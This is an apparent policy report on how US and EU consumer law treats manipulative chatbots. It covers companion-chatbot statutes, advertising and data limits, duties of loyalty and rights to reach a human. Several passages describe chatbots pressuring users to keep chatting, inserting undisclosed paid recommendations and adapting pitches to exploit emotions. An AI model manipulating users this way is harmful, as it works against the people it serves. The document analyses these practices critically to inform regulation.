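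The act's separate rules on AI agents apply to software that can enter into contracts for a consumer, including a retailer's own shopping assistant. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by lawyers at William Fry, explains that consumers would choose at first use whether to confirm every purchase, only some, or none. If the provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation whatever the consumer had chosen. The rules exclude financial services, so a bank's agent could recommend a loan without following them.

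### Whether Europe needs another law

Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission during its consultation that existing law addresses these harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. The technology trade group adds that authorities have yet to enforce the existing rules consistently, and that several regulators would oversee the same chatbot under different laws. Christoph Busch, a law professor quoted in *Digitalregeln*, disagrees, and his first impression is that the act fits well with current law and fills real gaps, including AI shopping agents. The proposal tries to limit duplication by letting other EU laws, such as the Digital Services Act, take precedence where they overlap.

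BEUC supports the proposal, and Domínguez de Olazábal welcomes the blacklist. Other critics told The Brussels Times that the Commission had given in to technology companies (*European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, 2026). The companies are right that the directive already forbids the student's false deadline, but it forbids the pressure much less clearly, so Article 10 would add most there.

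### Deception and unfairness in American law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it meets two conditions:

- it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances;
- it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do about a product.

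The FTC does not have to prove intent or an actual loss. When a company targets a particular group, such as children or seriously ill people, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message.

If the student lived in Ohio, the false deadline would be an easy case, because the FTC presumes that express claims are material. The chatbot's silence about files would be deceptive if it had presented the plan as the answer to losing coursework, since that implies a protection the plan lacks. But repeating true facts about a theft doesn't mislead anyone, so deception law would probably not cover this kind of pressure.

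Deception law can apply to an adviser that conceals whom it serves. In 2020, the FTC acted against LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. The site claimed its rankings were objective while selling higher places to lenders. A shopping chatbot that presents paid recommendations as its neutral opinion implies much the same thing, even if everything it says about each product is true. The FTC has also treated messages from software as a company's own deception. In 2014, it acted against JDI Dating, which sent new members flirtatious messages from computer-generated profiles to get them to pay to reply.

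A practice is unfair, even if nothing about it is false, when it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, a small harm to many people can be substantial, which makes the American harm requirement easier to meet than the one in Article 5 of the AI Act. 100,000 customers losing $240 each would almost certainly be enough. The statement also mentions undue influence over highly susceptible buyers, such as people with cancer who are sold fraudulent cures.

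The dispute would be about whether customers could avoid the injury. The shop would say the student could have declined the plan or closed the chat. The FTC could answer that people can't avoid influence they don't notice, and cite the book experiment, in which most users of the persuading chatbot reported no bias. The shop might also defend its recommendations as a benefit, since some customers need a protection plan.

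A companion chatbot that tempts users to stay when they say goodbye would be harder to challenge in the United States than under the European proposal. An extra minute and a half of conversation is a slight injury, and the 1980 statement says that emotional harm alone will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. The case would be much stronger if the app made false claims about its subscription or talked a distressed user into paying for months of it.

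For financial products, federal law also bans "abusive" practices. These include taking unreasonable advantage of a consumer's reasonable reliance on a company to act in the consumer's interests. The rule fits a bank chatbot that offers advice and steers people towards the account most profitable for the bank. The bank would argue that nobody reasonably expects its chatbot to be impartial, so whether the rule applied would depend on how the bank had described the chatbot.

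The states have their own consumer protection laws, many modelled on the FTC Act, and some go further. Texas prohibits "unconscionable" conduct, which includes taking grossly unfair advantage of a consumer's lack of knowledge, ability or experience. That definition fits some manipulation better than a ban on deception does, though "grossly" is a demanding standard. New York's main statute covered only deception until a law signed in December 2025 let the state's attorney general also act against unfair and abusive practices.

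Texas also has a specific ban on AI manipulation, in force since January 1, 2026. It applies only when someone develops or deploys a system intending to incite self-harm, harm to others or crime. It therefore does not cover a chatbot that sells unsuitable protection plans, or a companion chatbot that encourages self-harm without anyone having intended it to.

### What the FTC has said and done about chatbots

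In May 2023, an FTC staff article called "The Luring Test" warned companies about using generative AI to steer people into harmful decisions on matters such as money, health and housing. It said that manipulation can be deceptive or unfair when it leads people to act against their own goals, and that chatbots should clearly separate advertising from other answers. The article was advice and created no new rule.

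The FTC's best-known chatbot case was about advertising. DoNotPay had promoted its chatbot service as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. Because this was an ordinary deception case, the FTC did not need to examine how the chatbot influenced anyone.

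Two later FTC actions dealt more directly with chatbot conversations. In January 2025, the FTC referred a complaint about Snapchat's My AI chatbot to the Justice Department, citing alleged risks to young users. In September 2025, it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. It asked how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm. The FTC issued the orders as part of a study, without accusing any company of breaking the law.

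In December 2025 the FTC also cancelled an order against Rytr, a writing tool it had accused of helping people produce fake reviews, and said the order burdened AI innovation. It remained active against manipulative web pages. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the agency's claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made cancelling difficult. A chatbot that argued with every attempt to cancel would invite a similar claim. None of these actions tested whether a chatbot's truthful but manipulative words can be unfair.

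### Broad standards and blacklists

Europe's experience shows the weakness of relying on a broad standard. BEUC cites a Commission study from 2022, 17 years after the directive, in which 97% of the most popular websites and apps had at least one dark pattern. The study counted designs rather than violations, so some may have been lawful. But Domínguez de Olazábal notes that the directive often prohibited them, and that they spread anyway because regulators had to prove unfairness through a complex assessment each time. With a blacklist, regulators only have to find the forbidden design.

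A blacklist is easier to evade, and with chatbots this can happen without anyone planning it. If a company trains its chatbot to maximise sales and penalises every phrase on the list, training will favour whatever pressure the list still permits. The Commission would need months or years to add the new tactic, while a company can change a system prompt in an afternoon. Lists can also forbid too much. The technology trade group warns that a ban on repeatedly asking users to reconsider could cover reminders to turn on stronger login security.

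The proposal combines a list with a general ban, and Article 29 adds a prohibition on conduct that undermines the new rules. This is better than either approach alone, but whoever invokes the general ban still has to prove manipulation. EDRi (2026) asked for a broader duty of "structural fairness" across all digital services, and BEUC, in *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), asked for fairness by design to be part of professional diligence. Broader duties like these would cover more tactics but would not make any of them easier to prove.

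*Digital Fairness Act* (Albert, Sax and Helberger, 2026) traces manipulative design to business models that depend on engagement and to companies' advantages in power and information. The law could offset the information advantage by making companies prove more of the case. The current directive lets courts require traders to substantiate their factual claims. A similar rule for manipulation would make sense for chatbots, because only the company can test its system with and without a sales instruction. Such a test would show how much the instruction changed what people bought, but someone would still have to read the conversations to judge whether the chatbot had persuaded them with good reasons.

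The proposed rule for shopping agents avoids much of this problem because it depends on payments and conflicts of interest rather than tactics. Calo's warning sign for manipulation also depended partly on a conflict of interest. A commission shows up in the accounts however the sales pitch is worded. The rule's weak point is its remedy, which requires disclosure and confirmation. In the book experiment, disclosure did not significantly reduce the effect of the chatbot's sales pitch.

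## Limits on chatbot design, advertising and use of personal data

Some laws forbid particular chatbot features. A regulator can enforce them by showing that the feature exists, without having to show that it manipulated anyone. American states passed many such rules in 2026, mostly to protect minors who use companion chatbots. Rules about settings, payments and data are fairly easy to write precisely, but rules about emotional tone are harder because a manipulative chatbot and a kind one can use the same words. Legal scholars have proposed broader limits, including a duty of loyalty like the one lawyers owe their clients.

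### The main laws and bills

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since January 1, 2026. The enacted text, in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must give notices, have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit images from users they know are minors. The law does little about how a chatbot keeps people talking. An earlier version would have barred unpredictable rewards that encourage excessive use, according to a summary in BillTrack50's *Companion chatbots* (2025), but the enacted text contains no such ban.

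Governor Newsom signed a successor, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", on September 10, 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators must assess a new companion chatbot's risks to children before release and take measures to reduce them. Operators that admit minors must also limit session length and memory by default, and take reasonable measures to prevent fourteen kinds of behaviour, including claiming to have feelings and encouraging a child to hide their use of the app. These duties begin on July 1, 2027. Independent audits are required by 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt until 2032.

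SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's special rules for minors. It sets no date for the deletion, and most California bills take effect on the January 1 after the governor signs them. For the first half of 2027, minors may therefore have only the notice and self-harm protocol that protect all users.

New York has two laws on AI companions. The first, from 2025, requires notices and, as WSHU (2025) reports, a plan for detecting signs of self-harm and referring users to a crisis center. The second, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), bans twelve "unsafe AI companion features" for minors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026. It covers nearly any generative AI that holds a conversation, including general assistants. An operator may offer the features only to users it has found to be adults through an acceptable age check, so not knowing a child's age is no excuse. The attorney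 general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with companion-chatbot laws by September 2026. Nine of the laws take effect in 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* compares two of the most important, Washington's HB 2225 and Oregon's SB 1546, with SB 243.

*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) is a broader proposal, written as a model for legislators, that would protect adults as well as children and cover every kind of chatbot. It was drafted on behalf of the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. EPIC reports that more than 70 organizations have endorsed the model and that it has reached several state legislatures.

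| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Whom its limits on design protect |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Everyone (self-harm content); known minors (sexual content) |
| California's SB 1119 | Main duties start July 2027 | Minors |
| New York's 2025 law | In force since November 2025 | Everyone, through notices and a crisis plan only |
| New York's 2026 law | Takes effect January 2027 | Minors, and anyone whose age the operator has not checked |
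| Washington's HB 2225 | Takes effect January 2027 | Known minors, and users of chatbots directed at minors |
| Oregon's SB 1546 | Takes effect January 2027 | Users the operator has reason to believe are minors |
| Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act | Takes effect in 2027 | Minors, whose age the operator must try to estimate |
| People-First Chatbot Bill | Model for legislators | Everyone |

The state laws give almost no protection to adults who use a shop's chatbot. The design limits mostly protect minors, and Tobey and colleagues found that every state except Hawaii exempts chatbots used for business purposes. New York's 2026 law exempts a customer-service chatbot only if it cannot respond on other topics. Language models are hard to restrict in this way, so a shop could lose the exemption if its chatbot can also help with homework.

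### Rewards and pressure to keep chatting

Rewards are the simplest engagement feature to ban because an inspector can find a points system without reading any conversations. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that Oregon's law mainly targets rewards designed to prolong a minor's use, which would include points for long sessions. In *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), the Reason Foundation asked Washington's legislators for rules of this kind, which companies can test against concrete product features.

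By default, SB 1119 limits a minor to one hour per session and two hours a day with a company's companion chatbots, and it bars the app from sending push notifications. Only a parent can change these settings. The limits apply to good and bad conversations alike, so a student could lose access to a useful chatbot halfway through an essay. They also don't stop a chatbot from pressuring a child within the first few minutes, and a child who reaches the limit can open another company's app.

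Other provisions restrict what the chatbot tells the user. The Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225* requires reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that lead the chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, these include asking for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". SB 1119 has a similar clause. It is fairly precise because a violation requires both a request for money and a particular reason for it. A companion chatbot could still sell a new outfit for its avatar, as long as it didn't say it needed the outfit "to stay with you".

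Washington also restricts excessive praise and statements that discourage breaks. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that the law doesn't define "excessive praise" and could cover harmless conversation. Four invented messages to a 15-year-old show how the equivalent rules in California and New York might apply.

| Invented message | California's SB 1119 | New York's 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll be so sad if you go." | Operator must try to prevent it | Illegal |
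| "Before you go, I have one more thing to tell you." | Unclear | Probably legal |
| "Well done, that was a hard equation." | Legal | Unclear |
| "You were nervous about your exam yesterday. How did it go?" | Legal if a parent has turned on memory | Illegal |

The second message is the curiosity hook that De Freitas and colleagues tested. California might treat it as discouraging a break. Nothing on New York's list clearly covers it, since the list restricts optimizing for engagement only where this overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails. New York's attorney general can add features to the list by regulation, but only if they simulate companionship or deceive minors.

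A more exact rule could apply once a user says goodbye. The chatbot could answer warmly, for example by wishing a student luck in an exam. It could also raise a safety concern or mention that an order is incomplete, but it could not introduce a new topic or ask the user to stay. Regulators could test chatbots much as De Freitas and colleagues did, by having software say goodbye a few hundred times and classifying the replies.

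New York's list is more likely than California's to prohibit harmless replies. It bans "flattery or sycophancy" without defining either, while California restricts only praise disproportionate to the context. New York also bans replies framed as the chatbot's personal opinions, even when the user asks for them, so a chatbot could break the rule by telling a student which of two essay openings is better. The list also bans posing as a fictional or real person, which seems to rule out letting a class interview a chatbot playing Abraham Lincoln.

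In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Jim Steyer of the advocacy group Common Sense Media called New York's measure "the strongest kids’ AI safety bill in the country", and Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The Business Council of New York State argued that the bill would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. That may be true of some products, since an operator that cannot make its chatbot comply can exclude minors.

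How much effort a law requires matters as much as what it prohibits. California and Washington require "reasonable measures", so a company that tests its chatbot and fixes problems can comply even if one reply goes wrong. New York bans a feature that produces a prohibited reply "at any point" in an interaction, and no company can guarantee that a language model will never write one. Companies that license a chatbot from a developer have even less control, and Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) warns that they may not fully know what the chatbot can do.

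According to Tobey and colleagues, Connecticut forbids offering minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. This standard may be even harder to meet, because determined users can get most language models to misbehave.

Colorado is trying to make it easier to predict what counts as "reasonable." Its law requires measures against replies that simulate emotional dependence or isolate a minor from real-world support. Rules the attorney general proposed in August 2026 list what the office would consider, including whether effective safeguards were available and how well the company tested, monitored and corrected its chatbot. Companies would then know what records to keep, though still not exactly how much affection in a chatbot's replies is too much.

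### Claims to be a licensed professional

False claims to a professional licence are much easier to identify than excessive warmth. Tobey and colleagues report that several of the twelve companion laws, and at least eight other state laws on mental health chatbots, restrict claims that a chatbot is a mental health professional or can provide licensed care. Colorado's law also covers other professionals, including dietitians and attorneys. An inspector can record a chatbot's false claim to be a licensed therapist, and removing the claim doesn't make the chatbot less useful.

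The People-First bill would ban any "term, letter, or phrase" implying that a licensed professional provides or endorses a chatbot's answers, or that the answers are equivalent to a professional's. This would cover a chatbot named "Dr. Rosa", but the ban has no exception for true statements, so a hospital could not tell patients that its doctors had reviewed every standard answer. The bill would also prohibit telling users that their chats are confidential, even if the service does keep them confidential. An exception for claims the company can prove would fix both problems.

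A ban on titles doesn't stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice under an ordinary name. SB 1119 instead requires reasonable measures to keep chatbots from trying to diagnose or treat a child, with an exception for regulated medical devices. This covers more harmful advice, but also more useful answers. If a child describes an itchy rash after a walk in the woods, suggesting poison ivy could count as a diagnosis. Listing common causes and advising the child to show an adult probably would not.

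### Advertising inside a conversation

*The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) argues that the law should separate commercial from non-commercial conversations and prohibit undisclosed promotion in exchanges that users experience as friendship or care. The argument builds on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that each social setting has its own norms about the flow of information. People expect a salesperson to sell, but they expect intimacy and trust from a companion, so a product recommendation slipped into a conversation with a companion exploits an expectation that the app encouraged.

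Figueroa concedes that the loss from a single advertisement is likely to look trivial. The concern is the effect on millions of conversations, and on whether people can trust this kind of conversation at all. Subscription apps raise the same concern, because they may also carry advertising.

Banning only undisclosed promotion may be too weak, because sponsorship labels achieved little in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment. A stricter rule would keep paid content out of a companion chatbot's replies. This would be easy to apply to an app sold as a virtual friend, but general assistants are harder to classify, since a user may discuss a divorce and then ask for a cheap flight in the same chat. Lawmakers could avoid sorting conversations by requiring every chatbot to show advertising outside its replies. OpenAI and Microsoft already separated ads from answers as of May 2026, so the rule would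 not end advertising in chatbots.

From July 2027, SB 1119 bars operators from using personal information from a child's chat to target advertising. They may still use the child's age, approximate location and device, and any interest in goods or services that the child expressed during the session. All advertising must carry a label. A chatbot could therefore show a running-shoe advertisement to a child who asks about running shoes, but could not use a child's account of being bullied to sell a gym membership. The two categories overlap when a child asks for acne cream and mentions hating their face, because the request is an expressed interest but the reason for it is personal information.

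The People-First bill would bar companies from using anyone's chats to decide whether to show an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it. A company could still show every user the same banner, but it could hardly put a paid recommendation into a reply, because the model has to use the conversation to write the reply. So the bill would block the sales method used in the book experiment if publishers had paid for the promotion.

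However, the bill's definition of an advertisement covers only promotion in exchange for payment or something else of value from the brand. A shop that promotes its own goods receives no such payment, so the electronics shop could still use a student's remarks about a stolen laptop to sell its protection plan. The ban could also remove some useful recommendations, such as when a traveller asks for a hotel and the most suitable one has paid to appear. SB 1119 allows product recommendations that a child explicitly requests, but the People-First bill has no such exception.

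*2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists a Utah law, HB 452, as limiting both advertising in conversations with mental health chatbots and the sharing of chat logs for advertising. Covering only mental health chatbots makes the law easier to justify, because people reveal sensitive information to them and have little reason to want product recommendations from them.

Limits on third-party advertising do not stop companies from selling extras in their own companion chatbots. Figueroa describes a man whose wife found out he had paid $10,000 for extras in an app that simulated a girlfriend. The California and Washington rules on purchases that supposedly maintain a relationship would not have helped him, because they protect only minors.

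### Memory and personal data

A chatbot that remembers a user's worries can be more helpful, but it can also use them later to keep the user talking or make a sale. SB 1119 requires companies to turn off memory of past conversations by default for minors. Users aged 16 and 17 may return to a stored conversation, as long as the company doesn't use it to build a lasting profile of them. New York's 2026 law is stricter and bars chatbots from using, with minors, information about health or other personal matters that they learned more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session.

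Suppose a 15-year-old tells a cooking assistant about a nut allergy and returns the next day for a cookie recipe. California's definition of memory excludes information needed for the child's safety, so the assistant can leave out the nuts. New York's rule has no such exception and appears to require the assistant to ignore the allergy unless the child mentions it again. The twelve-hour limit is easy to test, but it does not distinguish protective uses of memory from exploitative ones.

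The People-First bill would let companies feed a chatbot only the personal data that users give it in conversation, unless users consent to the use of other data and it is necessary for something they have expressly requested. A customer who asks about a late parcel could let the chatbot look up the order, but the shop could not add the customer's purchase history to a sales pitch. An auditor could check this by inspecting the data the system sends to the model. The bill would also ban companies from selling chat logs and would let users download their own.

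The bill's limit on profiling is less precise. Profiling here means processing data to classify someone's personality or behaviour, and the bill would allow it only to the extent needed to fulfil an express request. The limit clearly covers a database that labels customers as impulsive or anxious. A language model may adapt to an anxious customer without storing any label, and the bill does not make clear whether that counts as profiling.

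Limits on the use of personal data protect privacy more reliably than they reduce persuasion. Personalization made messages only slightly more persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments, though it may matter more in sales.

### Adapting a pitch to the user's reactions

A chatbot can learn about a customer as they talk, even if its use of stored data is restricted. Louis Rosenberg, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, argues that regulators should at a minimum ban AI systems from using people's real-time feedback to persuade them, including what they say and the emotions they show. He fears that a chatbot could try facts, emotional appeals and appeals to insecurities in turn, see which work, and save the results in a "persuasion profile" for the next conversation.

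Taken literally, the ban would forbid most selling by conversation. If a customer says a laptop is too heavy and a chatbot recommends a lighter one, the chatbot has used verbal feedback to persuade, even though it is responding to a reason the customer gave. Rosenberg's target is a chatbot that responds to "it's too expensive" by trying to make the customer feel guilty. Both chatbots adapt to a reaction, so adaptation alone can't distinguish manipulation from good service.

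Two narrower bans would be easier to enforce. One would stop companies from detecting emotions in a customer's voice, face or writing in order to sell. Helplines could still use the same technology to recognize distress. The other would stop companies from training a chatbot to give the replies most likely to produce a sale or a longer session, or from choosing among its drafts on that basis. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model worked similarly. Auditors can inspect the training data and code of such a system.

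Neither ban would cover a chatbot that persuades users because it was instructed to, as in the book experiment. A law against this would have to restrict what companies can write in a system prompt, for example by forbidding secret instructions to favour particular products.

### A duty of loyalty

Some legal scholars would replace or supplement lists of forbidden features with a general duty. Jack Balkin, a Yale law professor, developed the idea in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). Patients and clients reveal private information to doctors and lawyers and can't easily check the advice they receive, so the law makes these professionals fiduciaries, who must act in the other person's interests. Balkin argues that users depend on online companies in a similar way, so the companies should owe them duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. These duties would be weaker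 than a doctor's, because companies could still earn money from personal data, but they could not win users' trust and then use their information against them.

In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog propose a duty that would forbid companies from processing data or designing technology in ways that conflict with the best interests of people who trust them. Their version suits chatbots well because it covers design. A companion chatbot that offers to reveal one more secret when a user wants to leave would probably breach the duty, even if no legislator had thought to ban that tactic. Ordinary kindness would not breach it, because kindness doesn't conflict with the user's interests.

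The duty of loyalty fits sellers less well. A fully loyal shop assistant would send customers to a cheaper competitor, and nobody expects that of a shop. The duty makes more sense for chatbots that companies present as advisers, companions or agents, because presenting them this way encourages users to rely on them.

Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen raised the best-known objection in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). A company's directors already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders. If the company makes its money by holding users' attention and selling advertising, serving users well may reduce its profits, and the directors can't be loyal to both users and shareholders. Khan and Pozen also worried that a vague duty would distract lawmakers from changing the business model.

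Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors must pursue profit within the law. Once a statute creates a duty to users, shareholders have no right to demand that the company breach it, just as they can't demand that a factory ignore pollution limits. This resolves the legal conflict, but a company that profits from long conversations would still have a commercial reason to interpret its users' "best interests" in its own favor, and a regulator would have to prove that interpretation wrong in each case.

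The law deals with the same temptation in human professionals partly through specific bans. American law forbids paying doctors to refer patients covered by federal health programmes, so prosecutors don't have to show that the money led to bad medical advice. A similar rule for chatbots sold as independent advisers would ban commissions from the companies they recommend. Regulators could check compliance from payment records, without restricting how warm or persuasive users wanted a chatbot to be. The ban would hurt people who now get free advice paid for by commissions, because some of those services would have to start charging or close.

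## The right to reach a human

Some lawmakers have given customers a right to ask for a person, because limits on a chatbot's design don't help someone who has been politely refused a refund and has no one else to ask. California's law, AB 1609, takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York City has proposed a rule that also covers whether automated service is useful, and the European Union has a narrower right for people who buy financial services online. Most of these rules cover how easily or quickly a customer can reach a person, but barely address what that person must be able to do.

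### Whom California's law covers

Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur introduced the bill in January 2026. His office's *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces "Right to Human Customer Service" Act* (2026) said it would give Californians "the right to speak with a real human". The enacted text, reproduced by GovBuddy, is instead headed "Customer Service Chatbots" and grants less than that.

The law applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally. They must offer a way to reach a person on every platform where they provide customer service, so a company with an old phone menu and no AI has the same duty as one with a chatbot.

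The bill defines a customer as a natural person whose account address is in California. This addresses one complaint from CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, which objected in April that the bill seemed to cover a Californian studying in New York. The student is covered if the account still shows a California address. The definition works badly for people without an account, such as the person in the CFPB's study who kept getting prompts to log in from a company's chat, because a company could argue that they are not "customers".

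CalChamber also objected that the bill covered free services. The final version covers only services that customers pay for, and excludes "services or parts of services that offer a free option" to people who could pay later. Someone using the free version of a music app therefore has no right to reach a person. A company might argue that offering a free version exempts its whole service, even for paying subscribers. The words "parts of services" support the narrower reading that only the free version is exempt, but a court may have to decide.

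Besides hospitals and credit reporting companies, the law exempts telephone and water services that comply with the state utility commission's service rules. It also exempts lines meant only for employees or for dealings between businesses. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, had opposed the bill in August because it would affect business-to-business services, though the group recognized that these were not the bill's intended focus.

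### One customer's request

Suppose a customer in Fresno buys a $600 refrigerator from a national retailer and it arrives with a broken door. The retailer's chatbot refuses a refund, so at 4 p.m. on a Tuesday the customer types "let me talk to a person."

The retailer must provide a "simple customer service feature" for such requests. It complies if customers can ask through commonly understood commands, prompts, menu selections or spoken requests. The law doesn't require customers to explain the problem or try the chatbot's suggestions first. But the retailer apparently doesn't need to display a button if typing "agent" works, which helps only customers who think to type it.

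The retailer must then make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer to an agent by 4:15 or to give the customer a specific appointment within one business day. The law doesn't let the customer choose between them, so a retailer could offer everyone an appointment and never connect anybody immediately.

Say the agent calls on Wednesday at 2 p.m. From then on, the retailer must try not to keep the customer on hold for more than 15 minutes at a time, or for more than an hour in total, including queues for a supervisor. Suppose the agent transfers the customer to the returns department after a 12-minute hold, the returns department transfers them to the warranty team after another 14 minutes, and the warranty team sends them back after 13 more. The customer has spent 39 minutes on hold, and the retailer is within both limits.

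The right to reach a human applies during the company's regular customer service hours, which the law describes as including ten hours a day over a five-day week or eight hours a day over seven days. A customer who buys a refrigerator from a chatbot at 9 p.m. on a Friday may therefore have to wait until Monday to ask a person about it. The law takes effect on Friday, January 1, a public holiday, so a company with weekday service won't have to provide anyone until January 4.

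The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests made by email, web form or voicemail. Pharmacies may also comply by returning a call within one business hour.

These terms are looser than those in earlier drafts. The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) describes a five-minute limit in the March version, and CalMatters' Digital Democracy, a database of California legislation, records several other provisions that later versions omit. The middle column of the table comes from the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), an analysis of the June 25 version.

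| Provision | March 2026 | June 25, 2026 | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a person | 5 minutes | 15 minutes, or an appointment | 15 minutes, or an appointment |
| Total time on hold | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Way to ask for a person | Not compared | "Simple, clear, and conspicuous" | "Simple" |
| Telephone service | Required of some companies | Not required if the company had none on January 1, 2026 | Not required if the company has none on January 1, 2027 |
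| Process for complaints about not reaching an agent | Required | None | None |

The committee's summary gives the deadline for an appointment as one hour, but the body of its analysis and the enacted law give one business day. Because of the change of date for telephone service, a company that closed its phone line after the governor signed the bill in September 2026 doesn't have to reopen it, as long as customers can promptly reach an agent some other way.

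### The good-faith defence

A company only has to make a good-faith effort to meet the time limits, which it does by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed and intended to achieve compliance. A 40-minute wait for an agent therefore doesn't necessarily prove that the company broke the law.

A prosecutor would have to look at how the company planned its service. Suppose it forecast 200 requests an hour to speak to a person and scheduled ten agents who could each handle six. They could handle only 60 requests an hour, so the company could hardly say it had intended to meet the limit. If it had scheduled enough agents and half of them caught the flu, it would probably have a defence. The law also excuses failures caused by emergencies, outages and other unforeseen circumstances beyond the company's reasonable control.

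The company holds most of the evidence for such a case, and the law does not require companies to record how long customers wait. Companies that expect to rely on the defence still have a reason to keep records, since they may need to show what their standards were. The Reason Foundation opposed the March version's time limits as too rigid, but also criticized its enforcement gaps.

The good-faith defence does not excuse a company from providing some way to ask for a person, or from posting its customer service number on its website if it has one. An investigator can check both in a few minutes. Failing to provide any exit from the chatbot is therefore the easiest violation to prove, while an exit that leads to a long queue is much harder to challenge. Only public prosecutors can bring a case, and penalties are up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one.

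### New York City's test of usefulness

New York City's proposal applies to companies of any size that do business in the city. Mayor Mamdani's administration called it the first of its kind in the country, according to Sundaram, although California had enacted AB 1609 three weeks earlier. The city would also regulate the quality of automated help, which is new.

According to Brinsa, a business that promises customer service would commit a deceptive and unconscionable practice by repeatedly and unreasonably sending people to menus that don't address their problem, or by giving them unresponsive, irrelevant or wrong information. The legal theory is that a company that advertises help but doesn't provide it has misled its customers about what they were buying.

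This could help the refrigerator customer before a human got involved. If the chatbot kept answering a complaint about a broken door with delivery times, the retailer could be liable for that alone. In California, the same answers would be lawful as long as the customer could ask for an agent. Much depends on whether a single wrong answer is enough to make a business liable. The rule would be workable only if the city focused on repeated failures or on errors that a business could reasonably have prevented.

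The city would presume that a business was breaking the rule if it used an automated system and gave customers no way to reach a person. The business could try to prove otherwise, so the rule wouldn't flatly require human service. The accepted route is a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", that puts the customer in a queue and gives an estimated wait.

If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the business could offer one of seven alternatives, including an email address, a contact form, the hours when staff are working, and a callback within a stated time. A callback is much better than the hours alone because the business has to follow up, rather than the customer having to start again. A business can also cause long queues by hiring too few people, so the exception could reward understaffing unless the city examines why the queue is long.

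At least once a year, businesses would have to count the contacts that their automated system settled without passing the customer to a person, and the customers who got in touch again within 72 hours. These figures would make it harder for businesses to present every customer who stops making contact as satisfied. AB 1609 has no equivalent requirement.

The fines are small for a large company, at $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each later one, but they could add up if the city pursued many violations. In a client alert, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects the city's consumer agency to enforce its rules more aggressively, with more money and staff.

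No business has to comply yet. The comment period runs until December 18, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026), so the text could still change. Commissioner Levine told reporters that the start date would depend on how many comments arrived, and that companies would then get time to adapt.

### Reaching a business in the European Union

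EU law has long required online businesses to be reachable, but the Court of Justice has interpreted this as a duty to communicate quickly and effectively, which does not have to involve a conversation with a person. In *Deutsche Internet Versicherung* (2008), a German car insurer sold policies online. Before customers signed up, it gave them an email address and a web form but no phone number, and it answered questions by email within 30 to 60 minutes. The Court held that the insurer had to offer a second rapid, direct and effective means of contact besides email, and that the web form could be enough. "Direct" meant without a third party between the customer and the insurer, and did not require a live dialogue. Customers who lost internet access after making contact could ask for a non-electronic channel.

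*Amazon EU* (2019) reached a similar result under a different law, the Consumer Rights Directive. A federation of German consumer organizations had complained that Amazon did not display its phone number clearly enough. The Court held that the directive did not require a company to set up a phone line if consumers could contact it quickly and communicate with it efficiently in other ways, such as an online chat or a callback.

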